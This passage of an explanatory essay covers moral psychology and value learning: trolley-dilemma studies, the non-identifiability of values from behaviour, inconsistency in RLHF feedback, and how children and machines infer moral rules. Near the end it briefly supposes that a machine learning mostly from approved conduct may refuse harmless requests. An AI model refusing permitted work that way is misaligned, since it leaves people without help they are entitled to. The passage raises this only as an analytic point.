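In the high-conflict scenarios, the patients' odds of endorsing the act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. For example, if 30% of healthy people would endorse an act, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 67% of patients would. Six patients is a very small sample, but in each of the 13 scenarios, a larger share of the patients endorsed the act than of either comparison group.

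Koenigs and colleagues conclude that emotion is necessary for normal judgment in these dilemmas. They suggest that the patients rely on explicit norms, one against harming people and one in favour of maximising total welfare. These norms are enough to condemn abandoning the baby. When the norms conflict, other people's aversion to the act usually counts against it, but the patients lack this aversion.

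Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser (2009), who defend moral grammar, instead argue in *The role of emotion in moral psychology* that the evidence doesn't show emotion to be necessary for moral judgment. They think judgments come from people's understanding of causes and intentions, and that emotion often follows. The patients' normal answers in most scenarios partly support this view, but not its strong version, which predicted normal answers in all of them.

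Defenders of a moral grammar can object to the wording of the question, since people can say that they would do something and still think it wrong, and a moral grammar is a theory of what people think permissible. However, Hauser's chapter includes early results from patients of this kind who were asked about permissibility, and they too permitted Frank's push more often than other people did. They were also less willing than others to permit refusals to help, such as throwing away a letter from UNICEF that asks for $50 to save 25 children, so the damage doesn't simply make people more permissive. Hauser and his co-authors thought the patients were attending mainly to consequences, and left open whether the deficit was one of competence or performance.

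The patients' answers may come from neglecting intentions rather than from a lack of emotion. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain-damage studies, reports that patients like these also tend to neglect intentions and judge acts by their outcomes. If so, they may be applying the moral rules to a faulty structural description of the case, in which it doesn't matter that Frank uses the man as a means. Hauser's chapter reports a similar pattern in about 80 people with autism or Asperger's syndrome. Of these, 40% judged Frank's push permissible, and as a group they saw no difference between Ned and Oscar, although the sample was too small to detect that difference reliably. The chapter attributes their answers to difficulty with intentions, but attributes the patients' similar answers to a lack of emotion.

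Studies of other patients provide some evidence that emotion plays a role. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, rejected sacrifices more often than healthy people did and showed more emotional arousal while deciding. But the evidence doesn't clearly favour Greene's dual-process theory either. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes the objection that Koenigs's patients had damage to an area Greene had linked to utilitarian decisions, so on his account one might expect them to make fewer of those decisions.

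Even if better experiments showed that aversion to violence makes people condemn Frank, they would leave open whether the aversion is an error. A utilitarian could say that the patients see the case clearly because nothing distracts them, while a defender of double effect could say that the patients have lost the ability to see what is wrong with the push.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from errors

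Researchers in value learning have a mathematical version of this problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes what a person does and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. But people don't always do what they value most. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore divide a person into two parts. The reward function R contains the person's values, and the planner p is whatever process turns values into behaviour, including all biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

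p(R) = π

The machine observes only the person's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann make its task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows π perfectly. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. So the person's behavior is compatible with every possible set of values.

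Take someone who calls Frank's push wrong and Denise's switch permissible. At least four readings fit her answers:

| Reading | What she values | How she gets from values to answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | that nobody uses a person as a means | she answers as her values require |
| Utilitarian's error | saving the most lives | she answers as her values require, except that she recoils from pushing |
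| Habit | nothing | she says "wrong" whenever a story involves pushing |
| Reversal | that people use others as means | she always gives the answer that serves her values worst |

New cases would normally help to decide between such readings. If she also condemns dropping the man through a trapdoor, the rule predicts this but a recoil from pushing doesn't. But a defender of the utilitarian reading can reply that she recoils from trapdoors too, and can say something similar about every further case as long as there is no limit on what the planner may contain. This is worse than ordinary underdetermination, in which rival theories usually make different predictions about some new case.

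The usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, can't distinguish a sensible account of someone's values from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate all the person's answers. The habit reading needs little more than that, so its program can't be much longer than the one for the shortest pair that fits. Reversing a reading adds only two minus signs, one for the values and one for the planner, so the reversed reading is almost as simple as the original.

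These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. One could invent a language that expresses the sensible reading in a single character, but only by building the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible reading is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. One of their reasons is that a sensible reading has to specify how strong every bias is. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence what they offer for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

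The theorem doesn't prevent psychologists from predicting verdicts. If they prefer simple explanations, they may well find a compact rule that generates all of a person's answers. But they can't learn from the answers whether to call this rule her value, her bias or her habit. Someone who only wants to describe moral judgment can perhaps leave that question open. A machine that is supposed to act on her values can't, because it should push the man if her values are utilitarian but not if the rule is what she values.

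### Defending assumptions about error

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly work out what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often reach the same conclusions. Since behaviour alone can't justify these conclusions, people must share prior assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose to build a few of them into the machine. Rawls's conditions for considered judgments are assumptions of this kind. So is Schwitzgebel and Cushman's view that philosophers would not, on reflection, accept the order of two stories as a reason to judge them differently.

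Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about a disease or a nuclear accident that threatened hundreds of people. Participants chose between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving everyone. When the options described how many would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, but only 32% did when the options described how many would be saved. This looks like an error, because the two descriptions seem equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel has challenged that assumption, suggesting that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the different answers reasonable. If he were right, the wording should have about as much effect when a scenario comes second as when it comes first. Instead, the share choosing the gamble was closer to 50% when the scenario came second, which supports treating the effect as an error.

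Outside evidence can help with Frank's case too. Cushman describes an aversion to pretend violence that predicts how harshly people condemn sacrifices. If the same aversion occurs when nobody can get hurt, it is a poor guide to harm. But calling it an error also assumes that a judgment about Frank should depend on harm. Someone who thinks violence is wrong in itself could reply that imitations of violence sometimes trigger even a healthy aversion to it.

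The choice of assumption can make an enormous difference. Many systems assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose what they value more and that their mistakes are random. For a yes-or-no verdict, this gives

P(permit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)),

where v is how much better the person thinks it is to act than to do nothing. Imagine someone who judges both cases many times and permits Denise's act 89% of the time and Frank's 11% of the time. The machine will infer a v of 2.1 for the switch and −2.1 for the push. But if its model of error includes a recoil that subtracts 4.2 whenever the act is a push, it will infer a v of 2.1 for both, and conclude that she really wants Frank to push the man. Both models fit her answers perfectly. Another thousand answers would only make the machine more confident in the conclusion its model favours.

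Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that a machine designed to allow only for random mistakes is misled by repeated, systematic ones. Researchers later studied how accurate a model of human error has to be. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in 2021 that a machine with the right model can learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, because the mistakes carry information about what the person wants. With the wrong model, it draws wrong conclusions from the same mistakes. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Dragan showed in 2022 that a very small but unfortunate bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large mistake about values. They also identified conditions under which the mistake about values stays in proportion to the mistake about behaviour. Under those conditions, improving the psychological model improves what the machine learns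 about values, even if the model remains imperfect. It is hard to know whether the conditions hold for moral judgments, where people disagree about what the errors are.

### Ratings with no settled view behind them

All these methods assume that the person has values for the machine to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question this assumption for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their responses, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that many people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues call such responses non-attitudes and distinguish them from genuine preferences,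 preferences that people construct on the spot, and faults in the measurement.

In two collections of feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, some people rated similar material more than once. Scores ran up to 100, and two ratings by the same person counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

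In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same prompt and reply. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. These pairs were selected for inconsistency, so we can't conclude from the 57% that most feedback is empty. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content people can have a preference about. They count changing scores for a greeting as non-attitudes, but changing scores for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as a constructed preference. Their view is sensible, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

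The inconsistency didn't average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic bias towards leniency. But someone who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 will also be very consistent, so removing inconsistent raters may favour strict people as well as careful ones.

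Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of noise would not deal with all this, because a response with no view behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and a single noise model would blur the two. They recommend showing raters some items twice, which would cost little for a small sample. Repetition won't catch every problem, since a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" may consistently answer a different question from everyone else. We also don't yet know whether removing or discounting inconsistent responses leads to better models.

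## What a learner must assume to get from cases to rules

Even if every verdict is reliable, a learner needs more than verdicts to arrive at a rule. Suppose that an act's permissibility depends only on whether each of five features is present: the harm is a means, the agent uses personal force, the victim has agreed, the victim is a relative, and the act saves more people than it harms. These features combine into 2^5 = 32 kinds of case. A learner who has heard verdicts on twelve kinds still has 20 to predict, and there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways to judge them. For any one of the 20, the act is permissible under exactly half of these ways and forbidden under the other half. A learner who considers them all equally likely therefore cannot use the twelve verdicts to predict the verdict on a thirteenth kind.

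To predict anything, the learner has to prefer some rules to others before hearing any verdicts. Statisticians call this preference a prior. A very strict prior might allow only rules that forbid an act if it has certain features and lacks certain others. Such a rule requires, excludes or ignores each of the five features, so there are 3^5 = 243 possible rules, compared with about 4.3 billion ways to sort all 32 kinds of case. Starting from one forbidden act, the learner can find the rule with five questions, each changing one feature of that act.

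This is roughly how experimenters use pairs of trolley cases, and it can go wrong. Suppose the true rule forbids harm that is either used as a means or caused by personal force. The learner starts from Frank's push, which has both features. When the learner removes either feature alone, the rule still forbids the act because of the other, so the learner concludes that neither matters. The true rule wasn't among the 243, and the learner can't tell this from the five answers.

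The number of candidate rules seems to affect human learners too. In the four experiments of *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, people faced several dilemmas and saw how their choices turned out. They learned less when following moral rules led to good outcomes than when weighing costs and benefits did. About half had chosen the cost-benefit option in the first dilemma, so an initial preference probably doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest it arose because people had only one cost-benefit strategy to learn but a vast number of possible rules, and the relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next.

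### What Gold and Horning proved

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve with unlimited time. Gold's learner hears an endless series of examples and names a grammar after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, it keeps naming the same correct grammar. If it hears only correct sentences, no method works for every language in a family that includes all finite languages and at least one infinite one. If the learner settles on the infinite language when the true one is a finite part of it, no sentence it hears will show that the guess is too broad. It could avoid this error by never guessing more than it has heard, but then it would never reach the infinite language.

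Labels remove this difficulty. If the learner also hears incorrect sentences, marked as incorrect, it can go through a list of all the grammars in the family and always name the first that fits every example so far. Each wrong grammar listed before the right one will eventually conflict with an example and be ruled out.

James Horning showed in his 1969 dissertation that a learner can infer a grammar from correct sentences alone, at least for a large family of probabilistic grammars, if the sentences are drawn at random with the probabilities the grammar assigns them. A grammar that is too broad leads the learner to expect sentences that never appear, and their absence gradually counts against it. Horning's learner also needs a prior that favours simpler grammars.

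Moral cases come with labels, since people call some acts permissible and others forbidden. In theory, this puts a psychologist or a machine in Gold's easier situation. Adults can learn from such labels. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants learned new moral rules from corrective feedback and kept applying them after the feedback stopped. But Gold's learner needs every label to be correct and every kind of case to turn up eventually, and it can never be sure it has found the right grammar. It also can't distinguish between weakly equivalent grammars, which sort every case identically, so the grammar it settles on may not be the one people have in their heads.

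A child is in a harder situation. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) reports that an analysis of conversations with young children found that parents rarely explain moral rules, and that their instruction is typically "no!" or "don't!". Children therefore hear about violations but seldom about where a rule stops applying. A child who takes a prohibition too broadly may never hear that the extra acts are fine, although she may notice that nobody objects to them.

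### Distinctions that nobody taught

The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus treats this shortage of evidence as a reason to believe in innate moral knowledge. Prinz's *Is Morality Innate?* sets out the argument about language on which it is modeled. By that argument, children have a certain rule by a certain age, before they have met enough examples to select it from the alternatives by general-purpose learning. So something innate and specific to language must have narrowed the alternatives.

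Mikhail applies this reasoning to double effect. As the philosopher Theresa Lopez explains in *Learning Moral Rules* (2018), he thinks people are unlikely to become sensitive to properties as abstract as means, side effects and battery through instruction or learning. Martin points out that this depends on the earlier argument that adults have a moral grammar. If people reach their verdicts on Frank and Denise in some other way, as Greene and Cushman think, children don't have to acquire double effect.

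Dwyer's version concerns the difference between moral rules, such as the one against hitting, and conventional ones, such as the one against wearing pajamas to school. Children start to treat the two differently between the ages of two and three. They see moral violations as more serious and as wrong whatever the authorities say. Yet parents don't explain the distinction, they punish both kinds of violation, and they differ widely in how they raise children.

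Other experiments confirm that young children know a good deal about rules. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed children a new game. When a puppet played it differently, three-year-olds objected, often by saying what one must or can't do. In 2010 Sandra Pellizzoni, Michael Siegal and Luca Surian found that children aged three to five were more willing to approve of harming one person to save five if it required no physical contact with the victim. Preschoolers also seem to share the presumption of good will in Mikhail's model. When an unfamiliar act has both a good and a bad effect, they tend to assume the good one was the goal.

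These results make it likely that children can represent acts in some of the ways a moral grammar requires. They are weaker evidence that the rules are innate, because three-year-olds could have learned them from experience. The children in the puppet experiment also enforced a rule that could not have been innate, which suggests that they learn rules of any kind quickly.

Prinz denies that children have poor evidence for Dwyer's distinction between moral and conventional rules. Parents tend to enforce moral rules by asserting their power and appealing to rights, and conventional rules by reasoning and appealing to social order. Researchers have observed this among parents of three-year-olds, and there is evidence of similar differences in Japan and India. Peers provide evidence too, since they tease a child who wears pajamas to school but get angry at one who starts fights. There is also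 some doubt about what children have learned. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008) questions the standard findings on the distinction, and Prinz notes that taking the last cookie without offering to share is a moral wrong but not a serious one.

Dwyer could reply that children commit only a few kinds of wrong yet come to condemn many others. No child learns from experience that it is wrong to be an axe murderer. Prinz answers that adults tell children not to hurt others, and that children can extend this formula to new cases. That explains how children come to condemn axe murder, but not how anyone learns the exceptions to the formula. The formula, taken literally, forbids Denise's act as well as Frank's. Prinz challenges nativists, who hold that moral knowledge is innate, to name an inference that children make despite insufficient instruction. The distinction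 between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is an obvious candidate, if children really do receive too little instruction in it.

A child raised without any moral training would be better evidence, but raising one would be unethical. The nearest case is Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799, apparently after growing up there alone. His teacher, Jean Itard, once tested him by dragging him towards a punishment closet after he had done his lessons well. Victor, who usually submitted to punishment, bit Itard's hand. Itard considered this proof that Victor had a sense of justice. But Itard had already been punishing him for stealing, so Victor had received some moral training by then. Prinz adds that even a rat can react violently when punishment replaces an expected reward.

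### The size principle

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that a general principle of learning can explain how people acquire moral distinctions without innate moral rules. Their co-author Lopez illustrates the principle with a word-learning experiment. Children of three or four who hear a new word for one Dalmatian apply it to dogs in general, but if they hear it for three Dalmatians, they apply it only to Dalmatians. Three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog".

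The calculation behind this uses Bayes' rule, which makes a learner's confidence in a rule h, after examples X, proportional to

P(X | h) × P(h),

where P(h) is the prior and P(X | h) is how probable the examples would be if h were the true rule. Suppose that someone picks each example at random from the kinds of act that the rule forbids. If the rule covers |h| kinds, each example has a probability of 1/|h|, and n examples together have a probability of (1/|h|)^n. The fewer kinds a rule covers, the more probable it makes the examples that fit it.

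Imagine a narrow rule against causing a certain harm, which covers 4 kinds of act, and a broad rule against causing that harm or letting it happen, which covers those 4 and 8 more. Five examples that fit both rules favour the narrow one by

(1/4)^5 ÷ (1/12)^5 = 3^5 = 243 to 1.

A learner who first thought the broad rule ten times as plausible as the narrow one would now think the narrow rule about 24 times as plausible as the broad one. But one violation of any of the other 8 kinds would eliminate the narrow rule.

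In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) describes how Nichols extends this to double effect in a later book. A child might make a classmate cry on purpose to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm and foresee that the classmate will cry as a side effect. Harms people cause on purpose are a subset of the harms they foresee. If a child hears only about harms caused on purpose, the size principle favours a rule that forbids only those.

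The odds of 243 to 1 assume that someone selects the examples from what the rule forbids, as a teacher might. Suppose instead that a child acts for her own reasons and a parent objects whenever she breaks the rule. How likely she is to grab a toy or hit her brother doesn't depend on whether the rule also covers letting harm happen, so five objections to such acts favour neither rule and the odds are 1 to 1. She can still learn the narrow rule, but only by noticing that nobody objects when she lets harm happen. Real childhoods presumably contain both kinds of evidence, and the strength of Nichols's explanation depends on how much of each they contain.

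The size principle can also make a learner too cautious. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* describes a model of how infants learn patterns in three-syllable sequences. With S possible syllables, S^2 sequences end in "di" and S^2 begin with a repeated syllable, but only S do both. With 20 syllables, each example that does both is therefore 20 times as probable under the combined pattern as under either one alone. The narrowest pattern is a list of the examples the learner has heard. If the five moral examples belong to only three of the four kinds that the narrow rule covers, they are (4/3)^5, or about 4, times as probable under a list of those three kinds as under the rule. Only a prior against lists prevents the learner from memorising the examples and learning nothing about new cases.

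### The experiments

Nichols and colleagues showed people examples of violations of an unfamiliar rule and asked which other acts would break it. According to a summary by the psychologist Jonathan Baron in a blog post, *Learning social rules* (2016), when the examples were all actions that caused an outcome, participants extended the rule to other such actions but not to failures to prevent the outcome. They included such failures only if some of the examples had been failures to prevent it.

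In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that a single example of an action was enough for people to infer that the rule covered only actions. The size principle alone hardly explains this, since one example in the imaginary case above favours the narrow rule by only 3 to 1. People apparently expected such a rule from the start. A nativist could say they were born with this expectation, but Ayars and Nichols suggest they had learned it from other rules.

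An expectation drawn from a pattern across earlier cases is called an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will expect a new bag to be all red after seeing one red marble from it. Similarly, a person who has learned many rules against doing things, and few against letting them happen, will expect the next rule to be against doing something.

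Ayars and Nichols tested this in three studies. In the first, people learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules against allowing one, and then considered a new rule. Those who had learned rules against allowing outcomes were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome. In the second, people who had learned three such rules were more likely to expect this than people who had learned one. In the third, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that an unfamiliar rule covered accidents than people who had read about laws that punish only actions.

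So a small amount of evidence can shift the expectation, at least in adults doing an artificial task. This doesn't show how they acquired the expectation, because an innate one could also shift with evidence, just as people can learn to eat bitter food.

Partington and colleagues measured the effect of rule size more directly. They told 480 adults about an island with about 100 inhabitants from two made-up groups, Hibbles and Glerks. Some members of each group wore ribbons. Participants watched a video of four ribbon-wearers from one group, each accompanied by the statement "This is against the rule." They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. The researchers varied the share of islanders in the group shown in the video. If the rule applied to everybody, four violations all from that group would be a striking coincidence when it made up 20% of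 the islanders, but unsurprising when it made up 80%.

The predictions in the table are for a learner who finds both rules equally plausible at first, treats the four examples as independent random draws, and answers in proportion to its confidence.

| Share of islanders in the group with the violations | Odds in favour of a rule for that group only | Predicted to apply the rule to the other group | Did so |
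|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

When the island had only one group, 71% applied the rule to a member of a new group. The effect is in the direction the size principle predicts, and an automatic tendency to limit rules to groups would not explain it, because the groups behaved identically in every version. But people applied the rule to the other group much more often than the calculation predicts. Partington and colleagues infer that people may be biased towards inclusive rules.

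However, a bias of a fixed size can't account for the figures. People would have to start out about 240 times as confident in the inclusive rule to produce the 28% in the first row, but only about twice as confident to produce the 48% in the last row. A mixture of people fits the figures better. If 28% always applied the rule to everyone and the rest followed the calculation, the three figures would be 28%, 32% and 49%. We can't tell from the averages whether the participants divided in this way.

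Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children, with violations from a group that made up either 20% or 80% of the population. Seven- and eight-year-olds responded to the size of the group as adults did. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions, although their explanations of it showed some sensitivity to the evidence. This is a problem for a theory meant to explain what three-year-olds already know. Defenders of Nichols's theory can point out that younger children make such inferences in simpler tasks. Three- and four-year-olds, for example, infer that someone likes blue flowers if that person picks them from a box that contains mostly red circles. Children may have the ability long before they can apply it to a rule about two unfamiliar groups.

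### What might still be innate

Nativists reply that the learning account assumes a great deal. A child can't count an example as an intended harm without the concepts of an agent, an intention and a cause. The size principle supplies neither these concepts nor the list of candidate rules. The count at the beginning of this section also depended on the learner already knowing which five features to look at. This is a fair point, but most of the concepts involved aren't specifically moral, since children also need them to understand why someone opened a cupboard. The concept of wrongness is harder to explain this way.

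Nativists also object that Nichols shows only how children could learn moral distinctions, whereas they claim that children probably don't learn them. The rules in the experiments are also far simpler than the ones adults apply to self-defence, duress, provocation or unreasonable risks. May, who is not a nativist, adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning has to explain broad rules as well as narrow ones. The size principle allows children to learn broad rules if they hear about enough violations of this kind. Whether they do depends on what parents say, which experiments with adults can't show.

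The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in *Moral nativism* (2010), accepts that the ability to think about norms develops reliably and is probably an adaptation, but denies that there is a persuasive poverty argument for morality. Adults organise the environment in which children learn, so the evidence children encounter isn't a random sample of human behaviour. Parents who react more strongly to deliberate harm than to side effects will provide examples of the distinction without knowing it, even if, as a nativist could object, they can't deliberately teach a principle they are unable to state. Lopez suggests that children learn the difference between actions and omissions this way. A parent may scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for failing to share his own.

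Sripada (2008), in *Nativism and moral psychology*, compares three models of what is innate in morality: rules, principles with settings that vary between cultures, and biases that make some rules more likely to catch on. Sripada favours the third model. A natural disgust at incest, for example, could make rules against it easy to learn and pass on, even though nobody is born with them. Sripada also doubts that moral rules pose the same learning problem as grammar, because they are usually simpler and closer to what a child can observe.

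Prinz's comparison with animals helps to show how far apart the two sides still are. The blue-headed wrasse, a fish that can change from female to male, has two innate settings, and circumstances select one. A starling can learn the songs of many other birds, so its ability to learn songs is innate, but the songs aren't. A universal moral grammar would work like the wrasse's settings. Sripada and Stich's theory, that people have an innate capacity to acquire norms, comply with them and punish violators, is closer to the starling. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, describes contemporary nativism as mostly concerned with specialised learning mechanisms, and the adaptations he discusses include learning biases that support culture. Prinz would resist even the starling comparison, since he thinks morality is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. The evidence on children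 fits an innate readiness to learn norms quite well, but it gives much less support to innate knowledge of double effect.

### What a machine needs

A machine needs a good prior, but the prior doesn't have to be innate. Its designers can write one in, or the machine can form overhypotheses from a large collection of known rules. The innateness dispute matters mainly because it affects what data the machine needs. If people's expectations about rules are innate, the evidence available to a child won't contain them, and a machine that learned from the same evidence could generalise differently. May suggests a similar test, in which a machine's failure to learn moral rules under the conditions children are in might be evidence against Nichols. But a machine can also learn from adults, whose verdicts reflect their expectations whether or not those expectations are innate, and it can query them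 about the cases on which its remaining candidate rules give different verdicts.

A learner also needs an assumption about acts that no rule mentions. Mikhail's moral grammar permits whatever it doesn't forbid. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols 2017) presents experiments on when learners assume that unmentioned acts are permitted. In a related experiment from 2018, adults who learned that mice may enter the red barn and the yellow barn inferred that mice may not enter the green one. People seem to assume that a teacher who lists permissions has listed them all.

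The choice of examples can therefore matter as much as their number. A machine that follows the size principle and learns mostly from violations will infer narrow prohibitions and permit everything else, including harms that nobody thought to mention. If it learns mostly from approved conduct, it will infer narrow permissions and may refuse harmless requests. Baron's objection to the learning account applies here too, since he thinks it makes sense to learn arbitrary rules and even laws narrowly, but that people can also ask what purpose a rule serves and extend it to other cases where it would serve that purpose. A machine that only finds the narrowest rule that fits its examples will reproduce their loopholes.

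If the machine learns from behaviour, it also has to separate rules from desires. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models how people do this by treating both as possible causes of an action. Someone who picks up litter is more likely to be meeting an obligation than enjoying the task, and an observer who assumes this can infer a norm.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) tested a similar learner in a simulated world, where it watched three experienced agents in the roles of cleaner, farmer and egalitarian. With more time, it found a larger share of the norms they followed. But in most cases, many of the norms it inferred were not among theirs. Some of the candidate rules logically implied others, so the learner often adopted several that overlapped. It also had a strong incentive to obey the norms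 it learned, so a norm that none of the agents believed in could still restrict its behaviour.

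## How far moral judgments vary across cultures

Children learn norms from the people around them, and those norms differ from place to place. Defenders of a universal moral grammar claim that people everywhere share the same basic rules, and they borrow an idea from linguistics to reconcile that claim with the variation.

### Shared principles with local settings

Around 1980, Chomsky and others proposed that all languages share certain principles, some of which leave open a choice, or parameter, that children settle by listening. One such choice is whether a sentence can leave out its subject. Italians can say just "piove" ("rains"), but English speakers must say "it rains". Luigi Rizzi argued in 1982 that other features of Italian come with this choice. Italians can put the subject after the verb, as in "ha telefonato Maria" ("has phoned Maria"), and they accept the equivalent of "Who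 do you think that will come?", which most English speakers reject. If Rizzi was right, a child who learns one of these features does not have to learn the others separately. Linguists can test the proposal by looking for languages that have only some of these features. Gary Gilligan checked about a hundred languages in 1987 and found that only some of the predicted links held.

Hauser expects moral parameters to work the same way. He says in his 2006 book that a newborn could build "a finite but large number of moral systems" (quoted in Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2008, *The psychology of moral reasoning*). His example is a child born in Pakistan, whose parameters, he says, are set so that a woman's family is obliged to kill her if she cheats on her husband. In his chapter he adds that in the American South it was once up to the husband to do the killing. The shared principle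 would presumably be that killing is wrong, and the settings would determine whether adultery is an exception and who may do the killing.

The example is crude. Honour killing is a crime in Pakistan and many Pakistanis condemn it, so growing up there doesn't give everyone the same setting. But the general idea still predicts that moral differences come from a limited set of options, and that changing one setting changes several judgments together. Hauser also expects a second morality to be as hard to acquire as a second language. It would count against the theory if some society lacked a supposedly universal principle, or if judgments varied by small degrees and independently of one another.

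### The same ranking in 42 countries

The difference between Denise's and Frank's cases appeared in every group listed in the Moral Sense Test, but most of the participants were American. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) had a much broader sample. About 70,000 visitors to a website saw pictures of a man in blue and a runaway boxcar, with text in one of ten languages. In one case, the man could divert the boxcar onto a side track where it would kill one person, as in Denise's case. In another, he could divert it onto a loop where one person's body would stop it, as in Ned's. In the third, he could push a large person off a footbridge, as in Frank's. Everyone answered all three cases in random order, and each country contributed at least 200 people.

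Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries, which can't be a coincidence, since three cases can be ordered in six ways. Klein's replication project had found the same order of switch and loop in 17 of 19 countries, and the two exceptions had small samples and no significant difference.

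Like the percentages from the Moral Sense Test, though, the ranking describes groups. The averages would fit a population in which 51% accept all three sacrifices, 21% accept all but the push, 9% accept only the switch, and 19% accept none. In that population, 70% would give the same answer to all three cases. The study establishes that in every country, more people draw the distinctions in the usual direction than in the opposite one.

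Like the earlier figures for Ned, the loop result counts against Mikhail's rules, which forbid an act that 72% of people accepted.

The participants were probably more alike than their nationalities suggest. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. Young, college-educated people in different countries may have more in common with each other than with, for example, farmers in their own countries.

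### Agreement on ranking and disagreement on level

Two cultures can rank the cases identically and still disagree about what is permissible. Suppose that the share of people who accept a sacrifice is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + c))),

where c depends on the case and a is the culture's general readiness to accept sacrifices. If one culture has the average figures of 81%, 72% and 51%, a culture whose a is lower by 1 will have 61%, 49% and 28%. The ranking is the same, but most people in the second culture reject both the loop and the push. A grammar is supposed to determine which acts are permissible, so agreement on the ranking alone gives it only part of what it needs. A machine that has to act has the same problem, since knowing that a push is worse than a switch doesn't tell it whether to throw the switch.

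Levels do vary a good deal. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, cite a 2012 survey by Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö that put the cases to large samples of Americans and Chinese. But levels also depend heavily on who answers and how researchers ask:

| Sample | Accept the switch | Accept the push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Sense Test, mostly Americans | 89% | 11% |
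| Ahlenius and Tännsjö, Americans | 81% | 39% |
| Ahlenius and Tännsjö, Chinese | 52% | 22% |
| Awad and colleagues, average of 42 countries | 81% | 51% |

For the push, the two mostly American samples differ by 28 percentage points, whereas Americans and Chinese within a single survey differ by 17. The Moral Sense Test asked whether the act was permissible, while Awad's website asked what the man should do. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen over recent decades, reaching about 45 to 60% among people born after 1990. Comparing acceptance rates is therefore useful only within a single study, and even there the kinds of people who take part may differ between countries.

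A single difference in readiness also can't explain the Chinese and American figures. If we lower *a* enough to turn the American 81% for the switch into the Chinese 52%, the formula predicts that 14% of Chinese participants will accept the push, but 22% did. Comparing only these two countries also exaggerates the difference between East and West, because in Awad's data the United States was among the Western countries most willing to accept sacrifices and China was among the Eastern countries least willing.

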